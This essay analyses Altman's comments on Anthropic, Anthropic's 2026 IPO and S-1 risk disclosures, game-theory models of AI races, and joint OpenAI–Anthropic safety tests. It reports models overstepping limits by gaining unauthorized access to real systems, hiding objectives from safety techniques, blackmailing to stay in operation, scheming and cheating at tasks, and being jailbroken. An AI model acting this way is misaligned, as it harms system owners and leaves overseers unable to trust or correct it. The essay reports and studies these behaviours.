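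The disagreement was also mainly about rules, because Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown three weeks earlier. Revell still thought Altman was resisting slower development in October, so the extent of Altman's support was unclear.

### How the November remark compares

Safety and business are hard to separate in Altman's answer at DealBook, as they were in these earlier disputes. In the Pentagon dispute, he defended Anthropic on principle while OpenAI stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble. A fair-minded answer in November could also help OpenAI. He was responding to a question about his rival, as he was in the Politico interview.

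Altman sounded more confident about Anthropic in February and April than he did in November. In the earlier disputes he called the company dishonest and authoritarian, and said it was using fear to sell a product. Those are claims about motives, which are at least as hard to see from outside as safety work. In November he made no such claims and admitted that he didn't know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe.

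In the spring, Altman suggested that Anthropic was overstating danger, or at least making money from it. In November, he wanted the industry to be more careful, which is Anthropic's usual position. His other statements suggest that he held both views all along rather than changing his mind.

Altman has warned about catastrophe from AI for more than a decade. Platformer quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and Amodei both signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April, the same month as the bomb-shelter remark, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman wrote afterward that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", which suggests he did not think the danger was only a sales pitch.

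Throughout these months, Altman objected mostly to how he thought people used fear. He told Axios in September that "doomerism" was really bad when people used it to gain power or control, and that blind optimism was bad too. Someone can consistently believe both that AI might escape human control and that a few worried companies shouldn't be the ones to control it, though the two beliefs favor different rules.

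By November Altman's emphasis had shifted, and he was asking for caution without mentioning elites or control by a few, at least in the answer that Katz quotes. In September he had also said that much more capable models were coming soon and would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios (2026). Such models would be a good reason to stress the danger more, as would the break-ins by OpenAI's own agents, but Altman didn't give either as a reason for changing his mind about Anthropic.

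Withholding a dangerous model from the public is one of the clearest forms of caution, yet Altman mocked Anthropic's promotion of Mythos just after the company had done so. His two positions are consistent only if he objected to the promotion and not to the decision to withhold the model. OpenAI's own restrictions in May make this reading more likely.

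## Opposite choices about going public

A few weeks after OpenAI restricted its own security model, both companies took the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it the option of listing once the SEC finished its review. OpenAI submitted a draft too. A confidential submission lets a company answer the SEC's questions before competitors can read the document, and still drop the plan.

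Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic as leading the AI race at the time, mainly because it had focused early on business customers. It also named Anthropic as one of three American companies that might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had ever done on a US exchange. By November, Anthropic was about to go public and OpenAI had decided to wait.

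### Altman's reasons for waiting

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September, after a bad week for public confidence in AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Shontell recounts in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). Altman told her that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety.

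He explained more fully that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and that the industry and governments had to work out how to cooperate. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company". He also told Shontell that he would have no problem disappointing investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop development.

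But OpenAI had been pointing to a 2027 listing for months, and its explanation kept changing. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) traces the sequence. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, first told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. In June, OpenAI was reportedly waiting until 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion and had turned down an earlier debut at a lower price. OpenAI gave safety as the reason only in September.

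Stan doesn't conclude that the safety explanation was false, and it may be true. OpenAI had more safety problems to deal with by September than when it first discussed going public in 2027, and a company can have several reasons for a decision. But by the summer OpenAI was already expected to miss 2026, so Altman didn't give up a planned 2026 listing for the sake of safety.

It's also not obvious how staying private makes AI safer. A private company can train models just as fast as a listed one, and its investors want a return too. The best argument for waiting is probably that a listing takes up executives' time and adds shareholders who can sue when a delay costs them money. One argument against waiting is that a listing forces a company to publish its risks and accounts. OpenAI would have had to disclose a third-quarter operating loss about 19 times Anthropic's. Altman didn't mention that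 loss as a reason to wait, but it would have made a $1 trillion valuation harder to defend.

Berkowitz and Phifer thought Altman had put the onus on Amodei, who called for slower AI development on the day the interview came out. It's awkward to ask for a slowdown while preparing to raise a record sum to build more powerful models. Amodei could reply with Anthropic's "race to the top" argument.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

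Anthropic (2026) made its S-1 public on 26 October, before deciding how many shares to sell or at what price. The risk factors, which list what could go wrong, fill more than 90 pages. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, compares this with 38 pages for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors contain more than four times as many words as Meta's did.

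A long list of risks isn't necessarily candid, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk that a company has already disclosed, so lawyers tend to list everything. The parts that describe past events are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

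Anthropic also told investors that it may become worse at judging its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model used inside the company could undermine that research or plant flaws in the training of later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

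That warning is directly relevant to Altman's "I don't know". He was talking about what a rival can see from outside, but Anthropic had already told the public that its own view from inside might get worse. It had also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI accident.

#### When safety costs money

The S-1 strongly suggests that safety and profit can conflict. Anthropic says its success depends heavily on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills takes this as an admission that commercial pressure could work against safety. Buyers of the shares also accept that a public benefit corporation may pass up profit.

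It's harder to tell how much profit Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its development unilaterally, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. An investor could therefore expect Anthropic's caution to cost relatively little unless its competitors agreed to be cautious too.

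Shareholders have already paid for some of Anthropic's other good intentions. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power booked years ahead, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But a company that is generous with its stock can still be careless with its models, so this is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable model.

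Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she asks whether American developers will loosen their models' guardrails as they face more competition from Chinese models that will answer almost anything. Experts cited in the article say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. It could therefore fall short of its purpose without any shareholder being able to prove it.

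#### Recursive self-improvement as a plan and a hazard

Anthropic also listed recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan, among the risks. According to Ortutay, the company warned that progress driven by its own models could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

The company made the warning more urgent in an amendment filed a week later, on 2 November. It said its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo explains that reaching it would bring extra safety rules into force.

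This matters for investors because Anthropic's safety policy might restrain the growth they are paying for. If AI begins to speed up the company's research dramatically, Anthropic will have its best opportunity to pull ahead of OpenAI at the moment its policy requires more care. Anthropic wrote that policy and can rewrite it, so the disclosure gives shareholders a reason to expect extra safeguards but doesn't guarantee that they will be strict.

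### Shareholders' votes and the states' demands

The Class A shares on offer carry one vote each. Another class, held mostly by strategic business partners, normally has no votes. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the general vote, so all other shareholders combined could not outvote it. Anthropic states on the S-1's cover that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some governance requirements, including the requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

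A structure like this can protect a mission from shareholders who want quick profits. In the ABC News article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations. But the structure also protects managers from shareholders who think the company is being reckless, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't force it to move faster or to be more careful.

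Public officials objected to this before the listing. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Then officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico, all states led by Democrats, wrote to Amodei and the board. 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑* (2026), a Chinese account published on 18 November, sets out what they wanted settled before trading began:

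- Anthropic should explain how it will manage the existential risks it has warned about, including loss of human control, blackmail by models and unauthorized access to real systems.
- It should give shareholders real power to hold the company to account, set an end date for the founders' special rights and disclose more about how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works.
- It should commit to public reports on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, liquidity, debt payments and profitability.

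Brooke Lierman, Maryland's comptroller, said the retirement savings of teachers, firefighters, police officers and other state workers were at risk. Laura Montoya, New Mexico's treasurer, called the demands a minimum and said every AI company should meet such standards before raising money from the public. If other officials agree with her, OpenAI can expect a similar letter in 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, also asked Anthropic for explanations before the offering.

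The second demand could work against the first. Ordinary shareholders might use greater voting power to make Anthropic more careful, but they might also use it to remove directors who delayed a lucrative model. Releasing more information about the Trust would carry much less of that risk and would help outsiders judge whether the Trust can do its job.

The demand for reports on delays is probably the most useful of the three. Anthropic says it wants AI development to slow down, while its valuation depends on very rapid growth. If it published what a three-month delay would cost, investors could price that in beforehand, and a later delay would surprise them less. Anthropic could object that competitors would learn from the figures how much pressure it was under. News of the letter came out only a day before trading began, so Anthropic could hardly have rewritten its governance in time without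 postponing the offering.

### The offering in figures

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised about $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at just over $97. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the offering overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever and that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of it for individual investors. That would be up to $16 billion in shares.

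Dividing $81.3 billion by $83 gives about 980 million shares. In its amendment of 10 November, Anthropic had planned to offer only 825 million at $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The banks that ran the sale had an option to buy extra shares, which may explain part of the difference. Such options are normally limited to 15% of an offering, and selling 825 million shares plus 15% at $83 each would have raised about $78.7 billion. So unless the option was unusually large, Anthropic or its existing stockholders must also have enlarged the main offering.

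Some of the $81.3 billion went to those existing stockholders, who, according to the November amendment, planned to sell just under 3% of the shares offered. If that proportion held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees.

Anthropic put no valuation on the cover of its prospectus, and published figures differ partly because people count different shares. Bot Mutiny took two sets of numbers from the filing. About 13.1 billion shares would exist after the offering. Employees and others could receive roughly 2.8 billion more through stock options and stock awards, which brings the total to 15.9 billion. Multiplying each total by the various prices gives these values:

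| Price per share | Compared with $83 | Value of existing shares | Value with options and awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | −16% | $0.92 trillion | $1.12 trillion |
| $78, top of the range | −6% | $1.02 trillion | $1.24 trillion |
| $83, offering price | – | $1.09 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | +34% | $1.46 trillion | $1.78 trillion |
| $97, approximate first close | +17% | $1.27 trillion | $1.55 trillion |

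One outlet could therefore have valued Anthropic at $1.09 trillion and another at $1.32 trillion on the same evening without either making a mistake. The larger total overstates the company's value somewhat, because people with options usually have to pay to turn them into shares. The smaller total is about 1% too low if Anthropic issued more new shares than it had planned on 10 November.

Neither method produces the $2 trillion valuation that Law360 mentioned in October, which was a forecast. To reach it, the shares would have had to trade at about $153, or $126 with options and awards included. Even the highest price paid on the first morning was too low.

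Investors who received shares at $83 and kept them had a combined paper gain of about $14 billion by the close. Anthropic and the selling stockholders might have received some of that money if they had set a higher price. Anyone who bought at the open had lost 13% by the end of the day.

### Whether the remark could have moved the price

Altman's answer was online hours before Anthropic priced its shares and a day before they first traded. So investors could have learned of it in time to cancel or reduce their orders.

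There is no sign that they did so in large numbers. The final price of $83 was $5 above the top of the range that Anthropic had announced eight days earlier, and the offering was larger than planned. Banks usually collect most of the orders for a new share in the days before they set the price, and a big investor would need a strong reason to withdraw at the last minute. The high price rules out a large effect, but not a small one. If Anthropic could have charged $84 without the remark, the difference would have cost the sellers nearly $1 billion, and nobody could tell from the final price.

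Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share by working out how the share normally moves with the market, then checking whether it moved unusually just after the news. Anthropic's shares had no trading history, and they didn't trade between the remark and the pricing. The drop from $111.50 to $97 is also weak evidence of the remark's effect, because Altman's answer was a day old by then and new shares often swing widely on their first day as early buyers take profits.

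Other news also gave investors reasons to buy and to sell. Nvidia had just reported results far above expectations, and its shares jumped in after-hours trading, according to headlines that 东方财富网 ran on 18 November. The site reported the same day that Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, wanted a half-point rise in interest rates in December unless the central bank signaled another rise in January. Good results at Nvidia tend to lift demand for AI shares, while higher interest rates tend to reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away. The states' letter and the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories say that Anthropic is not a safe AI company, also became public at about the same time. No one can tell from one closing price how much effect each of these had.

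Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might come closer to an answer. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% when disappointing third-quarter revenue figures came out in October. If similar bets were still open on the morning of 18 November, their prices in the hour around Altman's answer would show whether anyone reacted. The October fall was small even though it followed news of slower revenue growth. Altman's answer contained no new facts about the company, and investors could already read far more alarming statements in its S-1, so any effect on the price was probably too small to matter.

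### What doubt was worth to each company

Losing customers would have hurt Anthropic more than a bad day of trading. It courts businesses by stressing that it takes safety seriously, as Ortutay notes, and it relies on a small number of large customers and sales partners for much of its revenue. Mills adds that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If a few big customers lost confidence, revenue could fall while those payments stayed the same.

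Nolan reports that Anthropic had already warned in its risk factors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or insist on extra protections in their contracts. Doubts about safety could easily have the same effects.

The company also needed investors to stay confident after the first day. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, it had about $131 billion on hand before the offering. Adding roughly $79 billion brings that to $210 billion, less than a quarter of the $895 billion it has committed to spend. Most of the rest will have to come from revenue, loans or further sales of stock. At a lower share price, the company would have to give up more of itself to raise the same amount, and stock would be a less attractive way to pay staff.

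OpenAI could gain if doubts about Anthropic led its business customers to switch, since Codex competes directly with Claude Code. A company in OpenAI's position might also like staying private to make it look more responsible than a rival that sold shares.

But OpenAI also stood to gain a lot from Anthropic's success, because investors will compare the two when OpenAI lists. At its first close, Anthropic's existing shares were worth nearly 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The same ratio would value OpenAI at only about $750 billion. For OpenAI to reach the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted, Anthropic's shares would have to trade at about $130. The comparison is rough. It probably undervalues OpenAI because Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger next to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's much bigger losses are a reason to value it lower. Even so, a weak debut for Anthropic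 would have been bad news for anyone hoping to sell OpenAI shares at a high price in 2027.

Concern about one flaw in Claude would mostly help OpenAI, but concern that nobody knows how to build these systems safely would hurt both companies, and perhaps OpenAI more, since its agents had broken into other organizations' systems outside any test. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Altman's full answer encouraged the broader concern because it included OpenAI, so it would have been a poor way to take customers from Anthropic. The headline, which named only Anthropic, was more useful to OpenAI.

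The companies' choices about listing also changed how much each could know about the other. By 18 November, Altman could read in Anthropic's S-1 about its models' break-ins, its computing contracts and its expectation that AI would soon speed up its research. Amodei had no equivalent document from OpenAI, whose draft S-1 was still confidential. An S-1 can't prove that a company is safe, but Anthropic's provided at least some of the ways to judge it that Altman said were missing, which made it easier to judge than OpenAI.

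## Whether not knowing a rival's work makes an AI race more dangerous

Altman complained about both the AI race and not knowing what rivals are doing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives good reasons to fear the race, but its results on whether not knowing adds to the danger are mixed. Not knowing how careful a rival is can make a race more dangerous, but not knowing how capable it is may make a close race safer.

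### Why two developers race when both would rather slow down

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Leading the industry is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If only one races, it leads; otherwise, each has an even chance of leading. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both slow down, 25% if one races and 40% if both race.

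These invented numbers give the following average payoffs, with A's first:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 63, 63 | 30, 75 |
| A races | 75, 30 | 42, 42 |

Whatever B does, A gets 12 more by racing than by slowing down (75 instead of 63 if B slows down, and 42 instead of 30 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 42 even if neither is reckless or mistaken. Both would prefer the 63 they could have had by slowing down together.

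Developer A would race even if it could see everything developer B did, so more information wouldn't help by itself. The developers would need a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or an agreement they could check and enforce.

Caution usually takes money and time. In the AI race modeled in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay for them and move more slowly than those who don't. But only the careless developer bears the risk in that model, which fits a lawsuit or a lost customer better than a catastrophe that would also hurt competitors and everyone else.

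The dilemma also depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if one developer races and 60% if both do. If B slows down, A now gets 63 by slowing down too and only 60 by racing. But if B races, A gets 28 by racing and 24 by slowing down. A now does best by matching B, and it should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that B will.

In this version, ignorance can do harm because two developers who would both gladly slow down may race anyway if neither can tell what the other will do. This is probably the best argument for Altman's claim about the fog.

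*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of a catastrophe may not make everyone slow down. When the winner gains a large advantage, the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive. In the paper's model, the players can end up racing as if the risk didn't exist, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

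*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks any safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds. If the project fails, the disaster affects everyone.

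Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A losing team gets 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost could have a high e even without any personal dislike of its rivals.

Teams are also more tempted to cut corners when the maximum capability, µ, is small, because a team can then easily win by skimping on safety. When µ is large, differences in talent and resources mostly decide the race.

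Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, describes the pressure that leads there: a firm that cuts its precautions to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same. With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what they know, and can't go above 1:

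- If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If each team knows both capabilities, the stronger team chooses Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between them.

In an example with µ = 2 and e = 1, A's capability is 1.2 and B's is 1.0. If neither knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.5. A wins with a score of 0.6 against 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

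If A and B know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster doubles to 80%. B considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.0. A then has to cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay level.

When the gap is wide, though, knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. If A's capability is 1.8 and B's is 0.6, A chooses a safety level of 0.9 when it knows only its own capability, which leaves a 10% risk. If A can see how far behind B is, it chooses complete safety, because B can't catch up even by taking no precautions.

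Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. The formulas in the paper produce these figures for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

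Total ignorance is always safest in this model, but it isn't a realistic option for OpenAI or Anthropic, which test their own models all the time. Their situation is closer to the column in which each team knows only its own capability. Also revealing the rival's capability raises the risk in the first two rows, makes no difference in the third and lowers it in the fourth.

This is because a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. A team that can also see its rival's capability takes big risks whenever the two are close in capability, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

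Enmity can matter more than information. With µ = 2, halving enmity cuts the risk by more than 40%, whether or not the teams can see each other's capabilities. The number of competitors also greatly affects the risk. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in both other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have several serious rivals, so the overall danger might not change much if only those two knew more about each other's work.

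### When openness helps

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but luck matters in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a very similar model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m, the race's "decisiveness", is how much a small lead matters.

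A lead of 0.2, for instance, gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, a 73% chance if m is 5 and a 98% chance if m is 20. Cutting corners is much less tempting in a race with low decisiveness, because it adds so little to the chance of winning.

In this model, rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m), which is how reliably a lead in capability wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues worked through a case with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. Public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher. When m is about 6, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

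Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers think that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the buildup.

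But the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched that same year, started a race even though it gave the United States accurate information. President Eisenhower hadn't treated the American satellite program as urgent. After Sputnik he gave it priority, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months. The two countries turned out to be close competitors, which is when the model predicts that openness will do harm. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe, but they are a weak test of it because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

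It's hard to say which side of the crossover OpenAI and Anthropic are on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and high near the end, when people can see what it takes to succeed. Anthropic has warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, which suggests it thinks an early lead could become decisive. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting years later, which suggests that a lead hasn't been very decisive so far.

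I would expect both companies' beliefs about this to matter more than the truth, at least in the short run.

A company that thinks small leads are decisive will be tempted to cut corners, even if that belief is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger in this way.

Their basic model is probably too optimistic about AI in one respect, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they changed the model so that the loser's carelessness could also cause harm, both sides chose to be less careful, because each side's precautions protected it less when the other could still cause the disaster. This version fits AI companies better, since OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 when nobody had won any race.

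### Capability and care

Both models concern how much rivals know about each other's capability. In each, a team that knows its rival's capability can work out how careful the rival will be, because every team follows the equilibrium strategy. In reality, two companies with equally good AI models may take very different precautions, so a competitor could know a lot about one company's AI models and almost nothing about its precautions.

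Altman's remarks fit both kinds of ignorance. He was answering a question about Anthropic's safety practices, so his "I don't know" was mainly about how careful Anthropic is. His remark that Anthropic doesn't know "what we're doing" could refer to anything inside OpenAI. "Fog of war" sounds more like ignorance of capability, since commanders mostly want to know the enemy's strength and position.

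If he meant capability, the models only partly support him. Better information would help if one company was far behind and could stop straining to catch up, or if small leads didn't matter much. It could make the race more dangerous if the two companies were nearly even and both thought a few months' lead would decide everything.

Companies can reveal through their announcements that they are close, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in October 2026 when both said their AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked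 proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October.

The dates don't show what either company knew about the other's work. But after the announcements, each could see that its rival's AI could produce the same major result, which suggests that the gap between them was small, at least in this kind of mathematics. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning this leads both sides to take fewer precautions. Nobody can tell from a proof how carefully a company supervised the AI that found it.

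Altman has a better case if he meant not knowing how careful a rival is. In the more dangerous version of the payoff table, each developer slows down only if it is fairly confident that the other will, and evidence of the other's precautions can give it that confidence. Even in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, being able to check on a rival makes an enforceable agreement possible.

Evidence about a rival only helps if it is reassuring, though. In that version of the game, a developer that thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will slow down would slow down too, but it would start racing if it learned that the rival was careless. Disclosure could therefore speed up a race between careless companies, unless the prospect of it made them more careful beforehand.

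It's also hard for a company to show that it is being careful without revealing its capabilities. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was evidence of caution, but by explaining the decision, Anthropic also told every competitor what it could build.

### What the companies found when they tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested the safety of each other's public models. Each company ran its own tests in June and July 2025, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the four OpenAI models that Anthropic tested. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so the tests could run.

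One of the four areas OpenAI tested was whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. The Claude models also did best at following the developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's requests.

The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of the apparent failures were errors by the automatic grader, and after OpenAI accounted for these errors, the Claude models were about level with o3 on one jailbreak test.

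Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. This kept false answers low but made the models less useful. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models but also made more things up.

The last area was scheming, which includes lying, deliberately underperforming and gaming a task. OpenAI ran 13 artificial situations, developed with Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then got a strong reason to break the promise. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of scheming, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies overall. Some models identified that they were being tested.

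*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, reports that Anthropic's researchers judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than their own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model tried blackmail to stay in operation in some invented scenarios that gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity. Anthropic's methods included 50 automated investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns.

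Each company published results in which the other's models beat its own, which makes the exercise more credible than ordinary marketing, but it's still a poor basis for ranking the companies. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the two reports aren't directly comparable because each company used its own tests. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results, and its test set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

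The findings are also out of date, since both companies have replaced these models several times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes newer results, published by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in December 2026, on how often AI agents cheat at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. On this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to worry about other developers than about each other.

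#### The second round that apparently never happened

There is no public sign that OpenAI and Anthropic completed another joint exercise, but The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese account of that report, gives some of the terms. Earlier in 2026, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

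Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a second-hand account that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, and suggests some possible ones. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A rival's warning would also create a written record that could be used in court if the company released the model anyway and it caused harm.

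The promise not to keep data would have reduced the worry about distillation, but not the legal risk. Ehsan argues that voluntary testing is unstable because a company that agrees to it takes on a legal risk that its competitors avoid. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. The incentives resemble the prisoner's dilemma, but the companies overcame them at least once, in the 2025 exercise.

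In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). So Altman's "I don't know" two months later didn't mean that the companies had no contact. They could discuss common problems without showing each other their unreleased models.

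#### What a rival can't learn from testing a model

Joint tests could have made Altman's answer more informative. He could have said, for example, that Claude resisted some attacks better than OpenAI's models did and others worse. Such tests cover much of what people mean by protection against misuse, and some of what they mean by alignment.

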